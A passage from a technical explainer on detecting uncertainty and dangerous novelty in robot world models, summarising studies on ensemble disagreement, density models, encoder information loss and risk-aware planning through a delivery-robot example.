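Entropy and predicted variance describe how sharply a prediction favors one outcome. A 98% predicted chance of stopping before the kerb has an entropy of 0.14 bits, whether the model bases it on thousands of such stops in its data or extrapolates to a surface absent from those data.

Sometimes the training objective itself makes predictions too sharp. In the system that Singh audited, each network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training draws a random sample from that prediction and penalizes its squared distance from the true outcome y. On average, the penalty is

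(μ − y)² + σ²

This is lowest when σ is zero, no matter how noisy the robot is. For predictions one step ahead, the actual error was 1,827 times the predicted standard deviation. This false confidence did not affect the robot's policy, because the system penalized only the spread between the networks. The flaw also seems rare, since only one of 13 related code bases Singh inspected could train its variance this way.

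Developers of video models can change the sharpness of a model's predictions after training. Odyssey's *Introducing CaliBench* examines classifier-free guidance, a setting that controls how strongly a generated video follows its instructions. Lowering it made the predicted outcomes more varied, but fewer of the videos were usable. Changing the setting doesn't change what the model learned in training, so the sharpness of its predictions can't measure how much experience it has.

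Entropy can also be misleadingly low in unfamiliar places. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, trained agents in a maze with one room sealed off, then opened the room. A DreamerV3 model's entropy tended to be lower in the new room than in familiar places, with an AUC of 0.31 for detecting the new room, where 0.5 is chance. The room's walls looked like the others, so the model made confident predictions about a layout it had never seen. Disagreement among three separately trained models did even worse, with an AUC of 0.21.

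### Strange inputs that look likely

A density model scores the input rather than the prediction, but it may still fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of density model on small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of picture they had learned from, so a check that flags unlikely inputs would have missed the house numbers.

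One explanation is that these models favor simple images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that the models assign lower likelihoods to more complex images, and it adjusted the out-of-distribution score to correct for this. A density model trained on busy streets might therefore assign a high likelihood to a plain white street.

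*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives another explanation, which is that the inputs with the highest density need not be typical. For example, a bell curve in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the exact center, but nearly every sample lies about 32 standard deviations away, because a thousand small deviations add up. The most "likely" point is therefore unlike any real sample. The paper's test checks whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so it can also flag likelihoods that are too high. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

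These experiments used still images. In Seo and colleagues' car simulation, the joint density of latent states and actions worked well, so a density signal can be useful for a world model. But a developer should test it on plain, empty scenes as well as cluttered ones.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

A signal that works for one step can still fail over a long rollout. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased Dreams*, using recurrent latent models of the kind Dreamer uses. The models learned from camera images on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. Berger and colleagues trained two versions of the model on each task, one with continuous latent states and one with categorical ones, using five random seeds per version and a million steps per run. The signal was the disagreement among five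 small networks trained to predict the next latent state.

The main test had four steps.

1. For each trained model, choose ten familiar starting states, where disagreement is lowest, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it is highest.
2. Run the model forward for 50 imagined steps, ten times from each start, while the policy picks actions from the imagined states.
3. Translate the imagined latent states into body positions with a decoder trained for this purpose.
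4. Carry out the same actions in the true simulator and measure how far apart the imagined and true positions are.

In both versions of the model, the error grew along the rollout from familiar and unfamiliar states alike, but disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar states, and in those from unfamiliar states it began high but quickly fell to the same level while the error grew. The paper reports these results only as curves, each averaged over 500 rollouts per step. When the models received a new image at every step, their one-step predictions from familiar states stayed accurate and the errors from unfamiliar states shrank, so the problem arises when a model runs on its own predictions.

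Berger and colleagues attribute this to imagined states being drawn towards regions of the latent space that the training data cover well. Suppose the delivery robot imagines driving onto snow. Its first predicted state may resemble ordinary driving on pavement, and from then on the ensemble would be predicting what happens on pavement, where its members agree. With the earlier figures, disagreement would be 0.081 at the first step and 0.00025 at each of the other 49. The average over the rollout is only 0.0019, so a planner should use the highest disagreement so far rather than the average or latest value. This still wouldn't help with rollouts that start from familiar states, because their disagreement never rises.

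Berger and colleagues also found that the models consistently overestimated rewards. They ran imagined rollouts from 1,000 random starts per trained model and compared the predicted rewards with those the same actions earned in the simulator. A likely reason for the overestimates is that a trained agent's familiar states are mostly ones in which it is doing well, so a rollout that returns to familiar states also predicts success. A policy that learns in imagination may therefore be rewarded for behavior that fails in reality.

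For contrast, Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble that works directly on physical states, such as joint angles and speeds, for a similar simulated cheetah. When started from unfamiliar states, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty was high, so the failure was visible. This comparison and the evidence for the drift come from two-dimensional plots of a few rollouts, and they call their findings observations, not definitive results.

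The results for the four-legged robot partly support the contrast. Its model predicts 45 physical measurements, and after 100 steps its disagreement still ranked errors well. But physical-state models can also be stable and still settle on the wrong answer. Singh examined 17 simulators that, after 100 steps, predicted worse than assuming no change. In 15 of them, small disturbances did not grow along the rollout.

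In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested a different design, with five JEPA-type predictors sharing an image encoder. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with error when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when they were random. The drop matters because many planners begin by trying random actions. The imagined states did move towards the training data, but the results did not pass a stricter test for the effect Berger and colleagues describe. In two other model families, disagreement ranked errors better than chance, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42. Disagreement therefore still seems worth calculating in latent models, mainly for short rollouts with familiar kinds of action.

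### Successful grasps that never happened

A video model's wrong prediction can look convincing. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave video world models the first image of a real recording and the commands that followed, then compared the generated video with what had happened. In one example, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed a successful grasp.

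The benchmark tests seven models on picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated test recordings fail, so a model can't score well by always predicting success. A vision-language model checks whether the predicted image at the end of each attempt matches the real outcome, for example whether the gripper is holding the cup. The table shows the scores out of 100 for the five models tested on one two-armed robot.

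| Model | First 30 seconds | Whole episode (about two minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 |

The models predicted the robot's own movements much better than the effects of those movements. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the arm's position and 45 for the object's. The commands largely determine the arm's path, but the object's path depends on exactly where the gripper touches it.

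Training data can bias a world model towards predicting success, because most recordings show robots doing their task properly. Duan and colleagues included failed or clumsy attempts in their own training recordings, about 20% of the total, so that models would learn what mistakes lead to. The benchmark's scores cover every kind of wrong outcome, so they don't show how often a model predicted success for an attempt that failed, and the benchmark doesn't measure uncertainty. Still, a system that relies on its predicted images, like Yuan and colleagues', could approve a grasp that will fail.

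### The planner finds what the alarm misses

A planner's search tends to find its model's errors, and an uncertainty check may not prevent this. Suppose the delivery robot compares 1,000 routes. The model correctly values 900 of them at 10 points, but it values the other 100 at 15 when they are worth nothing. An uncertainty check removes 95 of these bad routes. If the robot picked randomly from the remaining 905, it would take a bad one about 0.6% of the time. But the planner picks the route with the highest predicted value, so it always takes one of the five bad routes that the check missed.

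A detection rate measured on ordinary recordings can therefore be very misleading. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) compares plans that exploit a model's errors to adversarial examples, inputs that cause a network to make confident mistakes. It reports that standard planners can produce such plans and that the released latent world models it tested can't detect them.

Making the model more accurate on average doesn't necessarily solve this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with low prediction error can still rank policies in the wrong order. If the salted street is worth 10.0 and the short cut 9.9, an error of 0.2 can reverse their order.

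A model can also be right about most of the scene and wrong about what an action does. Vakalis studied three trained copies of LeWorldModel, the small JEPA by Maes and colleagues, on the simulated cheetah. The predicted change in the latent state broadly resembled the true one, but the models' predictions of how an action would affect the cheetah's speed were worse than predicting no effect. This failure could easily have gone unnoticed in an error score averaged over the whole latent state. Five models of another design did not fail as badly, so the problem isn't common to all latent world models.

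### Counting the evidence behind a prediction

Wen and colleagues propose a model called LucidWM that estimates how much experience supports each prediction. It is designed for world models with categorical latent states, in which each latent variable takes one of K values. In DreamerV3, the output layer, or head, that predicts the next value uses the formula

p = 0.99 × (the network's probabilities) + 0.01/K

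The second term keeps any outcome from having a probability of zero.

Compare this with a prediction based on counting. It starts with a weight W spread evenly over the K outcomes, as if from W imaginary observations, and adds S real ones:

p = (1 − u) × (observed frequencies) + u/K, where u = W/(W + S)

The doubt u is the share of the prediction that doesn't come from experience. Suppose the delivery robot has braked on wet leaves eight times. It stopped early six times, stopped late twice and never reached the kerb. With the usual W = 2, the doubt is 2/10, and the predicted chances are 67%, 27% and 7%. On a surface it has never braked on, the doubt is 1 and each outcome has a predicted chance of 33%.

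DreamerV3's formula has the same form, but with the doubt fixed at 0.01. Solving 2/(2 + S) = 0.01 gives S = 198, so the fixed doubt is equivalent to having 198 observations of every transition, whether the transition appeared in training a million times or never. In the wet leaves example, a doubt of 0.01 would make the chance of reaching the kerb 0.3%, not 7%. With W = 1 instead of 2, S would be 99, but it would still be the same for every transition.

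LucidWM calculates S from the outputs the network already produces, so it needs no ensemble. Fitting the recorded outcomes doesn't determine S, because different amounts of evidence can give the same probabilities. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls S towards zero everywhere. Training on recorded transitions pushes S back up for those transitions, and S should stay low elsewhere.

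The model then carries the doubt along the rollout. The trust in one step is (1 − u)/0.99, and the trust in an imagined state is the product of the trust in every step that led to it. If two steps cross snow with a doubt of 0.4 each and the rest are familiar, trust falls to 0.61 after the first and stays at 0.37 after the second. An earlier doubtful step therefore still lowers trust after the rollout returns to familiar latent states, unlike in Berger and colleagues' rollouts, where the return hid it. When choosing actions, the planner multiplies each predicted reward by the trust at that point. If the short cut's 12 points all come after the snow, they count as 4.4, so the planner chooses the salted street, which scores 10.

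Wen and colleagues compared LucidWM with 17 other uncertainty signals on four world-model designs, using 11 of those signals in each of two tests. In the first test, the maze with the newly opened room, LucidWM's AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 and was the highest for every design. In the second, they replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. LucidWM rose more than any other signal in all 16 combinations of model and task, although sometimes only slightly.

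Across 20 consecutive recorded falls of a simulated cheetah, the doubt crossed its alarm threshold before every fall, typically four steps ahead, while the entropy of the same predictions gave no alarm for any of them. The result doesn't include how often the doubt's alarm sounded when no fall followed.

In another demonstration, an agent had to find an object in a maze after the researchers repainted part of a dead end. The agent took 362 steps when it ignored its uncertainty and circled there, compared with 190 when it turned back because of that uncertainty. This was a single pair of runs with the same network and random seed. The new paint was harmless, and turning back helped because the path was a dead end. If the object had been in the repainted part, the same caution would have delayed the agent.

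The benefit was smaller in a larger test in Crafter, a survival game. At each step, the agent chose among eight imagined futures, with or without weighting them by trust. Across 50 runs of 1,000 steps each, weighting by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps, or about 7%.

All of these tests took place in simulation, and none used a model with continuous latent states. The proofs that doubt measures the amount of experience treat each state-action pair separately, like an entry in a table. A neural network shares parameters across pairs, so evidence about one situation can lower its doubt about another. If the encoder gives black ice nearly the same latent state as wet pavement, LucidWM will count all its evidence about wet pavement as evidence about the ice, and its doubt will stay low.

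## What if the encoder discards the detail that matters?

If the encoder gave black ice the same latent state as wet pavement, LucidWM would miss the ice. So would any signal calculated from that latent state alone, however well designed.

### Two scenes with one latent state

Let E be the encoder, o₁ an image of wet pavement and o₂ an image of black ice. If E(o₁) = E(o₂), then for any signal S and any action a,

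S(E(o₁), a) = S(E(o₂), a)

because S receives the same input both times. S could be ensemble disagreement, a density or LucidWM's doubt. An engineer can lower the threshold until the alarm goes off on ice, but it will then go off on every wet street as well.

If the two kinds of scene produce overlapping but not identical latent states, the alarm's detection rate on ice can exceed its false-alarm rate on wet pavement, but by at most the share of latent states that don't overlap. With a 90% overlap and a 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm can detect at most 15% of icy stretches.

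More data doesn't help if the encoder stays the same. Suppose the delivery robot's developers add winter recordings in which half of the wet-looking stretches are ice. Half a second after braking, the robot's speed is 0.50 metres per second on the wet stretches and 1.25 on the icy ones. All five models learn to predict the average, 0.875, so they agree. Models that also predict a variance represent the difference as random noise. The uncertainty therefore looks aleatoric, although a better encoder could remove it.

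Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that if an encoder trained without labels keeps only what its training task needs, and the label that matters is independent of that task, the latent state contains no information about the label. They tested detectors on photographs in which familiar and unfamiliar classes look much alike, such as faces showing an expression left out of training. On facial expressions and car models, six detectors trained without labels had AUCs of 0.46 to 0.55, close to chance, while a simple detector trained with labels reached about 0.7. Detectors trained without labels can do well on the usual benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images come from another dataset and differ from the familiar ones in many other ways.

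The argument applies only to a single moment. The two cases become distinguishable once the robot brakes on ice and its speed fails to drop, because the latent state does include speed. As in the earlier example, this evidence comes too late if the kerb is a metre away.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reproduced this problem with a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice. The camera can't distinguish the two until rice spills. Here the sensor misses the detail, not the encoder, but the effect on the alarm is the same. A world model that used only the camera estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for over half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened only once.

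Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to choose thresholds that would let through about 12% of spills. With a full bottle, both versions spilled in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only version blocked 82% of pours and the version with touch blocked 40%. Calibration made the camera-only robot safer mainly by making it block most pours, whether the bottle was full or empty.

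### What each training objective keeps

An encoder trained to reconstruct pixels keeps whatever reduces total pixel error, which favors large, high-contrast areas. Suppose a sheen of ice changes 200 pixels by 2% of their range, while a parked van changes 1,000 pixels by 30%. Omitting the sheen adds 200 × 0.02² = 0.08 to the squared error, and omitting the van adds 1,000 × 0.3² = 90. If the latent state can represent only one of them, training will favor the van.

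Researchers call the loss of small objects "object vanishing". *Dreaming* (2020) reports it in an early Dreamer agent on robot-arm tasks, and *MuDreamer* (2024) gives the example of the small ball in a cup-and-ball task. Visual distractions make it worse because, as *TaskSense* (2026) points out, reconstruction encourages the latent state to preserve information from the whole image, even parts that don't matter for control. Removing reconstruction can make the latent state lose other details. The agent in *Dreaming* did better with small objects, but on a running task it lost the checkered floor pattern it needed to judge its speed.

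A JEPA's encoder can drop whatever is hard to predict, but it can also fail by keeping only what never changes. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) describes an encoder that copies a fixed background and ignores everything that moves. Its latent state stays constant within each video, so the next state is trivial to predict. Backgrounds differ between videos, so the latent states still vary enough to satisfy the training term that guards against collapse, and the total loss is zero.

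They tested this with videos of a moving dot. When each video had its own fixed background noise, the JEPAs mostly failed to keep the dot's position, while a reconstruction model kept it at moderate noise levels. *H-JEPA* (2026) objects that the zero-loss example shows that such an encoder is possible but not that training prefers it, and tries to prove that training does. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) found the same failure in two architectures and attributes it to the contrastive training objective they share.

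One remedy, which *H-JEPA* uses, is to have the model also infer the action from two successive latent states. This forces the encoder to keep information about whatever the agent's actions change. In the dot experiments, this worked with every kind of noise, but with three dots the encoder lost useful information about things other than the agent. A delivery robot trained only this way might encode its own speed but leave out a nearby cyclist.

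Value-equivalent models such as DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess and Atari games, keep even less detail. MuZero's latent state is trained to predict rewards, future returns and the choice of action, but not to reconstruct the image. If the delivery robot's reward depended only on the number of parcels delivered, and frost had never delayed a parcel in the recordings, nothing in this kind of training would make the encoder preserve signs of frost.

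### Low error from an empty latent state

Complete collapse, where the encoder makes every latent state the same, is easier to notice than milder forms. For example, if an encoder shrinks all its latent numbers to a tenth of their size, the squared error falls to a hundredth of its previous value, even though the model predicts no better. A low error is therefore evidence of a good model only if the latent state still varies with the details that matter.

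To prevent collapse, LeWorldModel projects its latent states onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes departures from a bell curve along each one. This rules out a constant latent state but doesn't determine which details produce the variation. When Maes and colleagues later trained a decoder to turn imagined latent states back into pictures, it recovered the overall scene but not always finer details such as the angle of the robot's gripper.

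### Why an encoder has to discard something

An encoder that kept everything would cause a different problem, because it would also keep noise that can't be predicted. Researchers who study curiosity describe an agent that seeks out prediction error and keeps watching a television showing random static because it can never learn to predict the static. A cautious agent that treated prediction error as a reason to stop would never move past the television.

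The delivery robot could face this "noisy TV" problem near a shop window with a video screen. Suppose the screen makes the squared pixel error vary between 60 and 120, and a slide on ice adds 10. A threshold high enough to ignore the screen would usually miss the slide. If the encoder discards the screen, the normal latent error might stay below 0.1, and a slide that adds 0.56 would be easy to detect.

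The dot experiments support this. When the background noise changed at every step, the JEPAs ignored it and kept the dot's position, even when the noise got stronger and their settings stayed the same. The reconstruction model did much worse unless the researchers retuned it. Latent prediction error therefore works as an alarm partly because the encoder discards information. But whether a detail is noise depends on the task. A robot can ignore glitter on the pavement while looking for house numbers, but should treat it as a warning when braking.

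### Does latent error measure physical surprise?

The best evidence that latent error can respond to physics comes from tests with pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, the forerunner of V-JEPA 2. Its prediction error was higher on the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Untrained networks, a model that predicts pixels and two multimodal language models were much closer to 50%.

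The results varied by type of event. A smaller V-JEPA scored 84% to 86% on IntPhys when objects vanished, jumped or changed shape. On GRASP, it did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions, color changes or objects passing through one another. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) later used more realistic scenes and objects that were harder to track. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% on it, compared with 96.4% for people.

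In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) distinguish what a latent state contains from what its prediction error responds to. They tested two sizes of V-JEPA 2, a pixel-reconstruction model called VideoMAE2, and three models that take actions as input: LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. They did not run every check on every model.

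| Check | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Can a simple classifier tell possible from impossible events using the latent states? | 58% correct for V-JEPA 2, 49% for VideoMAE2, 50% for basic pixel statistics |
| Geometry | How far do changes in appearance and physics move the latent state? | In V-JEPA 2's last layer, a hue change moved it about four times as far as a physical violation |
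| Action | Same outcome, right or wrong action | Wrong actions raised the error in all three action models |
| Appearance and still frames | Same physics, new color; or one frame repeated | Color changed the error, and still frames often scored higher than real motion |
| Physical validity | Possible and impossible events in matched settings | Impossible events had the higher average error in only one of two settings |
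| Calibration | One threshold carried over to new scenes | 54% balanced accuracy |

The physical-validity check used 256 simulated scenes in which a ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap. The larger V-JEPA 2 was given the first second of each scene and predicted the next three. The ball then either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling, so each outcome was physically possible in only one of the two settings. The last three rows of the next table use a single threshold, chosen on 24 other scenes.

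| | Solid platform | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Possible event | Ball stops | Ball falls through |
| Impossible event | Ball passes through the platform | Ball stops in mid-air |
| Error, impossible minus possible | −0.0067 | +0.0069 |
| False alarms | 100% | 38% |
| Misses | 46% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 27% | 81% |

The average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not stopping was possible. A sudden stop may be harder to predict than continued motion. This is worrying for the delivery robot, because on ice it keeps sliding when it should have stopped. If its model behaved the same way, a slide could produce less error than normal braking.

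Appearance also had a large effect. In the Push-T task, one change of hue raised DINO-WM's error by 0.050, while a wrong action raised it by 0.003. For JEPA-WM, the increases were 0.017 and 0.003. Objects rarely change color, so an abrupt change could count as a real surprise. Color also affected error without an abrupt change, since recoloring entire videos of colliding objects, dominoes and water lowered the smaller V-JEPA 2's error. Different lighting alone could therefore make an alarm less sensitive.

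These results qualify Maes and colleagues' own test of LeWorldModel, in which the error rose significantly when objects jumped to a new place but not when colors changed. Hristov and colleagues found a clear response to color in the same model over 256 episodes. In 233 of them, painting the block the agent's shade of blue raised the error more than painting it orange, although the two changes were equally large in the image.

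The new results don't contradict V-JEPA's 98%, for three reasons. First, the platform test involves solidity, on which V-JEPA had already done poorly. Second, Garrido and colleagues mostly compared each impossible video with a nearly identical possible one, whereas a robot on a street has to judge a single video against a fixed threshold. When they did test single videos, from IntPhys and using the peak error, V-JEPA did at least as well as people. Third, the new test used a different model in one family of simulated scenes, with few cameras and colors, so it doesn't show how often the reversal would occur on real streets.

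Even a detail that survives encoding may have little influence on the alarm. A classifier could extract a little physical information from V-JEPA 2's latent states, so the encoder does not discard all of it.

### Ways to recover the detail

A better encoder can help only if some sensor records the detail. Kim and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift the pan before the wax passes 72°C. An ordinary camera shows temperature poorly, so overheating can go unnoticed even after it happens. They compared three world models, each with its own safety filter. The last column estimates how much an encoded observation reduces uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot.

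| World model | Pan lifted (20 trials) | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera only | 15% | 22% |
| Ordinary and thermal cameras | 100% | 85% |
| Ordinary camera, trained to predict thermal images too | 100% | 15% |

The third model had the thermal camera only during training. Without temperature readings afterward, it lifted the pan at more variable temperatures and, on average, earlier than the model with both cameras. The extra training seems to have taught the model that lifting reduces the danger, but not when the danger begins. Training on measurements of grip might similarly teach the delivery robot to brake early without enabling it to detect ice.

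Training on safety-relevant labels can also help the encoder keep relevant details. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) trains the world model to reconstruct only the parts of the image that a mask marks as relevant. If the mask omits something important, the encoder may drop it, so the method uses a second predicted mask to catch some of these omissions. Labels can help a detector only with details the encoder keeps. This limit also applies to Foresight's failure labels if its encoder stays fixed.

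A reconstruction check avoids the indistinguishability argument by decoding the latent state and comparing the result with the camera image. This can expose large losses, such as a missing pedestrian, but in the earlier example black ice would add only 0.08 to the error, far less than a video screen would. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a detector based on reconstructing images had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.55. A decoder may be more useful during training. *SC-JEPA* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds one to a model that predicts failures in industrial plants and servers, because prediction alone can make the latent states too abstract.

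Using several encoders helps if they lose different details. The results from *Dreaming* suggest that encoders with different training objectives might lose different details, since one lost small objects and the other lost the floor pattern. Two predictors that share an encoder, as DINO-WM and JEPA-WM do, don't provide this protection. Each additional alarm also adds false alarms.

For a known hazard, the simplest solution may be to monitor the raw sensors. The delivery robot could halve its speed whenever the pavement looks wet and a thermometer reads below 2°C, or it could compare its wheel speed with the movement seen by its camera. Neither check depends on the encoder. The temperature check would slow the robot on many harmless winter days, and neither check would help with a hazard the engineers hadn't considered.

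Developers can test an encoder before they rely on it. They collect pairs of safe and dangerous scenes that otherwise look alike, and train a small classifier to tell them apart using only the latent states. Overall accuracy can be misleading if most scenes are safe. With the ordinary camera, Kim and colleagues' classifier was right about the wax 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%. Even if the classifier succeeds, the developers still have to run the alarm on the same pairs, with the threshold it will use on the street, because the prediction error may respond to something other than the danger.

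## How can dangerous novelty be told from harmless novelty?

Even an encoder that kept every important detail would not be enough to tell dangerous novelty from harmless novelty, because most new things a robot encounters are harmless. In December the delivery robot sees ice for the first time, but it also sees strings of lights, inflatable snowmen and people in red hats.

### Four cases

A situation can be familiar or new to the robot, and it can be safe or dangerous.

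| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A dry, empty pavement | A road with fast traffic that the robot crosses every day |
| New | An inflatable snowman in a front garden | Ice just before the kerb |

Disagreement and surprise can at best show whether a situation is new, not whether it is dangerous. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 situations in a week: 900 familiar and safe, 20 familiar and dangerous, 70 new and safe, and 10 new and dangerous. A perfect novelty detector would go off 80 times. Seventy of those alarms would be needless, and the detector would miss 20 of the 30 dangers. A better ensemble or threshold wouldn't help, because the detector already identifies novelty perfectly.

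Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor for an image classifier should catch the inputs the classifier gets wrong, rather than those unlike its training data. When they moderately brightened photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would discard four correct answers for each wrong one, and it would still accept unaltered photographs that the classifier got wrong.

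A robot's wrong prediction may not matter. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away, which is less likely to cause a collision than failing to detect a nearby tree. They want engineers to judge the robot as a whole system and to measure uncertainty by its effect on the robot's goal. That effect can change from moment to moment. At high speed, one missed detection may make a crash unavoidable, while at low speed the drone might tolerate several in a row. Engineers also need to judge the robot's response to uncertainty this way, since a drone that lands whenever its vision becomes unreliable might land on a busy road.

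Whether a new detail is harmless also depends on the robot's policy. Ward and colleagues' world model became more uncertain about both a recolored block and a slippery one. The new color doesn't change how the block slides, but it could confuse a policy that learned to push a blue block.

### When avoiding uncertainty causes collisions

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested what happens when a planner treats model uncertainty as its measure of danger. A simulated robot crosses an arena of 10 by 10 metres, with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, to reach a goal at least 4 metres away. It measures distances with 32 laser beams but can't directly observe how the obstacles are moving. At each step, the planner compares 50 rollouts of ten steps each and picks the cheapest. Apart from a small charge for large actions,

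cost = predicted distance to the goal + λ × risk

Wang kept the model and the planner the same, reused the same 200 starting layouts, and changed only the risk term. It was one of the following:

- **Model uncertainty:** ensemble disagreement along the rollout.
- **Measured distance:** how close the planned path comes to the obstacles the robot currently observes.
- **Time to collision:** how soon the path comes within 40 centimetres of one of them.
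- **Learned collision predictor:** the output of a small network trained on about 50,000 examples, each labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision.

The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision. The AUC measures how well states that led to a collision are ranked above others.

| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
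| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | Not reported |
| Measured distance | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

The likely reason is that uncertainty was only weakly correlated with closeness to an obstacle. Over about 50,000 states, the correlation was 0.11 overall, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Once the robot had observed a moving obstacle, the models could predict its path easily, so their predictions agreed. Their predictions differed more in open areas where they had little data. A planner that avoided disagreement therefore left some of the open space and took narrower gaps, where collisions were more likely.

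The obstacles were familiar dangers, one of the four cases. The training and test runs came from the same kind of arena, so a novelty signal wouldn't be expected to respond to the obstacles. The experiment is good evidence against using uncertainty as the only measure of risk, but it doesn't test how well uncertainty detects new hazards, which is its intended use.

The comparison's design also favored the other signals. The basic cost doesn't include collisions, so only a useful risk term could make the planner steer around obstacles. MOPO, by contrast, subtracts uncertainty from a reward that may already penalize failure. In Seo and colleagues' block-pulling task, a filter that already avoided known failures did better when it also avoided uncertainty. The perfect score for measured distance isn't surprising, because a collision means that the distance has become too small.

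The harm from the uncertainty penalty is less certain than the benefit from the other terms. The rise from 26% to 34% is 16 more collisions in 200 runs. Wang reports no test of this difference. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The reductions to 14% or less are much too large to attribute to chance.

This workshop paper covers one simulated arena and uses an ensemble of only three members. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can observe only part of its surroundings and the cost jumps suddenly, as in a collision. Where the robot can observe everything and the dynamics are smooth, Wang writes, uncertainty penalties "behave more sensibly".

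### Surprise on ordinary roads

Prediction error has a similar weakness, since an event can be hard to predict without being dangerous. Jaiswal (2026), in *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, trained a small JEPA on the position, speed, heading and type of up to 21 road users in recordings of city driving. The model predicts the latent state of the second half of a five-second clip from the first half, and its prediction error is the surprise score.

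Jaiswal then ranked all 1,322 clips, including those used for training, by surprise. Of these, 577 (43.6%) counted as complex, based on existing tags for things like unprotected turns and pedestrians on crossings. The table shows how many of the most surprising clips were complex. Average precision summarizes this over the whole ranking.

| Ranking | Top 5% | Top 20% | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
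| Trained JEPA | 56.1% | 55.3% | 0.512 |
| Same network with random weights | 65.2% | 50.0% | 0.489 |
| Each road user keeps its current velocity | 50.0% | 39.8% | 0.438 |
| Chance | 43.6% | 43.6% | 0.436 |

The trained model did modestly better than chance, and an untrained network achieved about two-thirds of that improvement. The untrained network did better than the trained model in the top 5%, but this group contains only 66 clips, and Jaiswal attributes the result to sampling variance.

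The individual tags show why the score would make a poor danger alarm. The most surprising tag was stopping at a traffic light with no car in front, which is routine. Being near several pedestrians was among the least surprising, perhaps because cars near a crowd tend to move slowly and steadily. A driver would still want to be careful there, even if the next two seconds were predictable. The tags describe complexity rather than danger, so even if the score had matched them perfectly, that would not have shown that surprise identifies hazards. Jaiswal proposes the method mainly for finding interesting clips in large datasets, where a modest improvement over chance can still save work.

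### Uncertainty about the outcome

Engineers can measure uncertainty about something that matters, such as whether the robot will crash, rather than how unfamiliar its input is. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has only driven under white ceilings and enters a building with black ones. A novelty detector would raise an alarm, although the ceiling has no effect on driving.

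1. An encoder turns the camera image into a range of possible latent states.
2. A decoder trained only on familiar scenes turns samples of these into images that resemble the training data.
3. Several collision predictors estimate, for each image and the planned steering, how soon the robot will crash.
4. The program calculates the average μ and the standard deviation σ of these estimates, and asks a person for help if μ − βσ is below two seconds.

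If the ceiling is black, the redrawn images may show it in various colors, but the corridor keeps the same shape, so the predicted times hardly differ. An unfamiliar object in the corridor might become a box in one image and bare floor in another. Suppose the estimates average 5 seconds with a standard deviation of 2. With β = 2, subtracting β standard deviations from the average leaves 1 second, and the robot asks for help. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the result would be 4.8 seconds and the robot would drive on.

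McAllister and colleagues trained the system on recordings of a small remote-controlled car in one building and tested it on recordings from another. They varied the threshold and counted how many crashes each signal would have prevented if the car had driven itself for a given share of the time.

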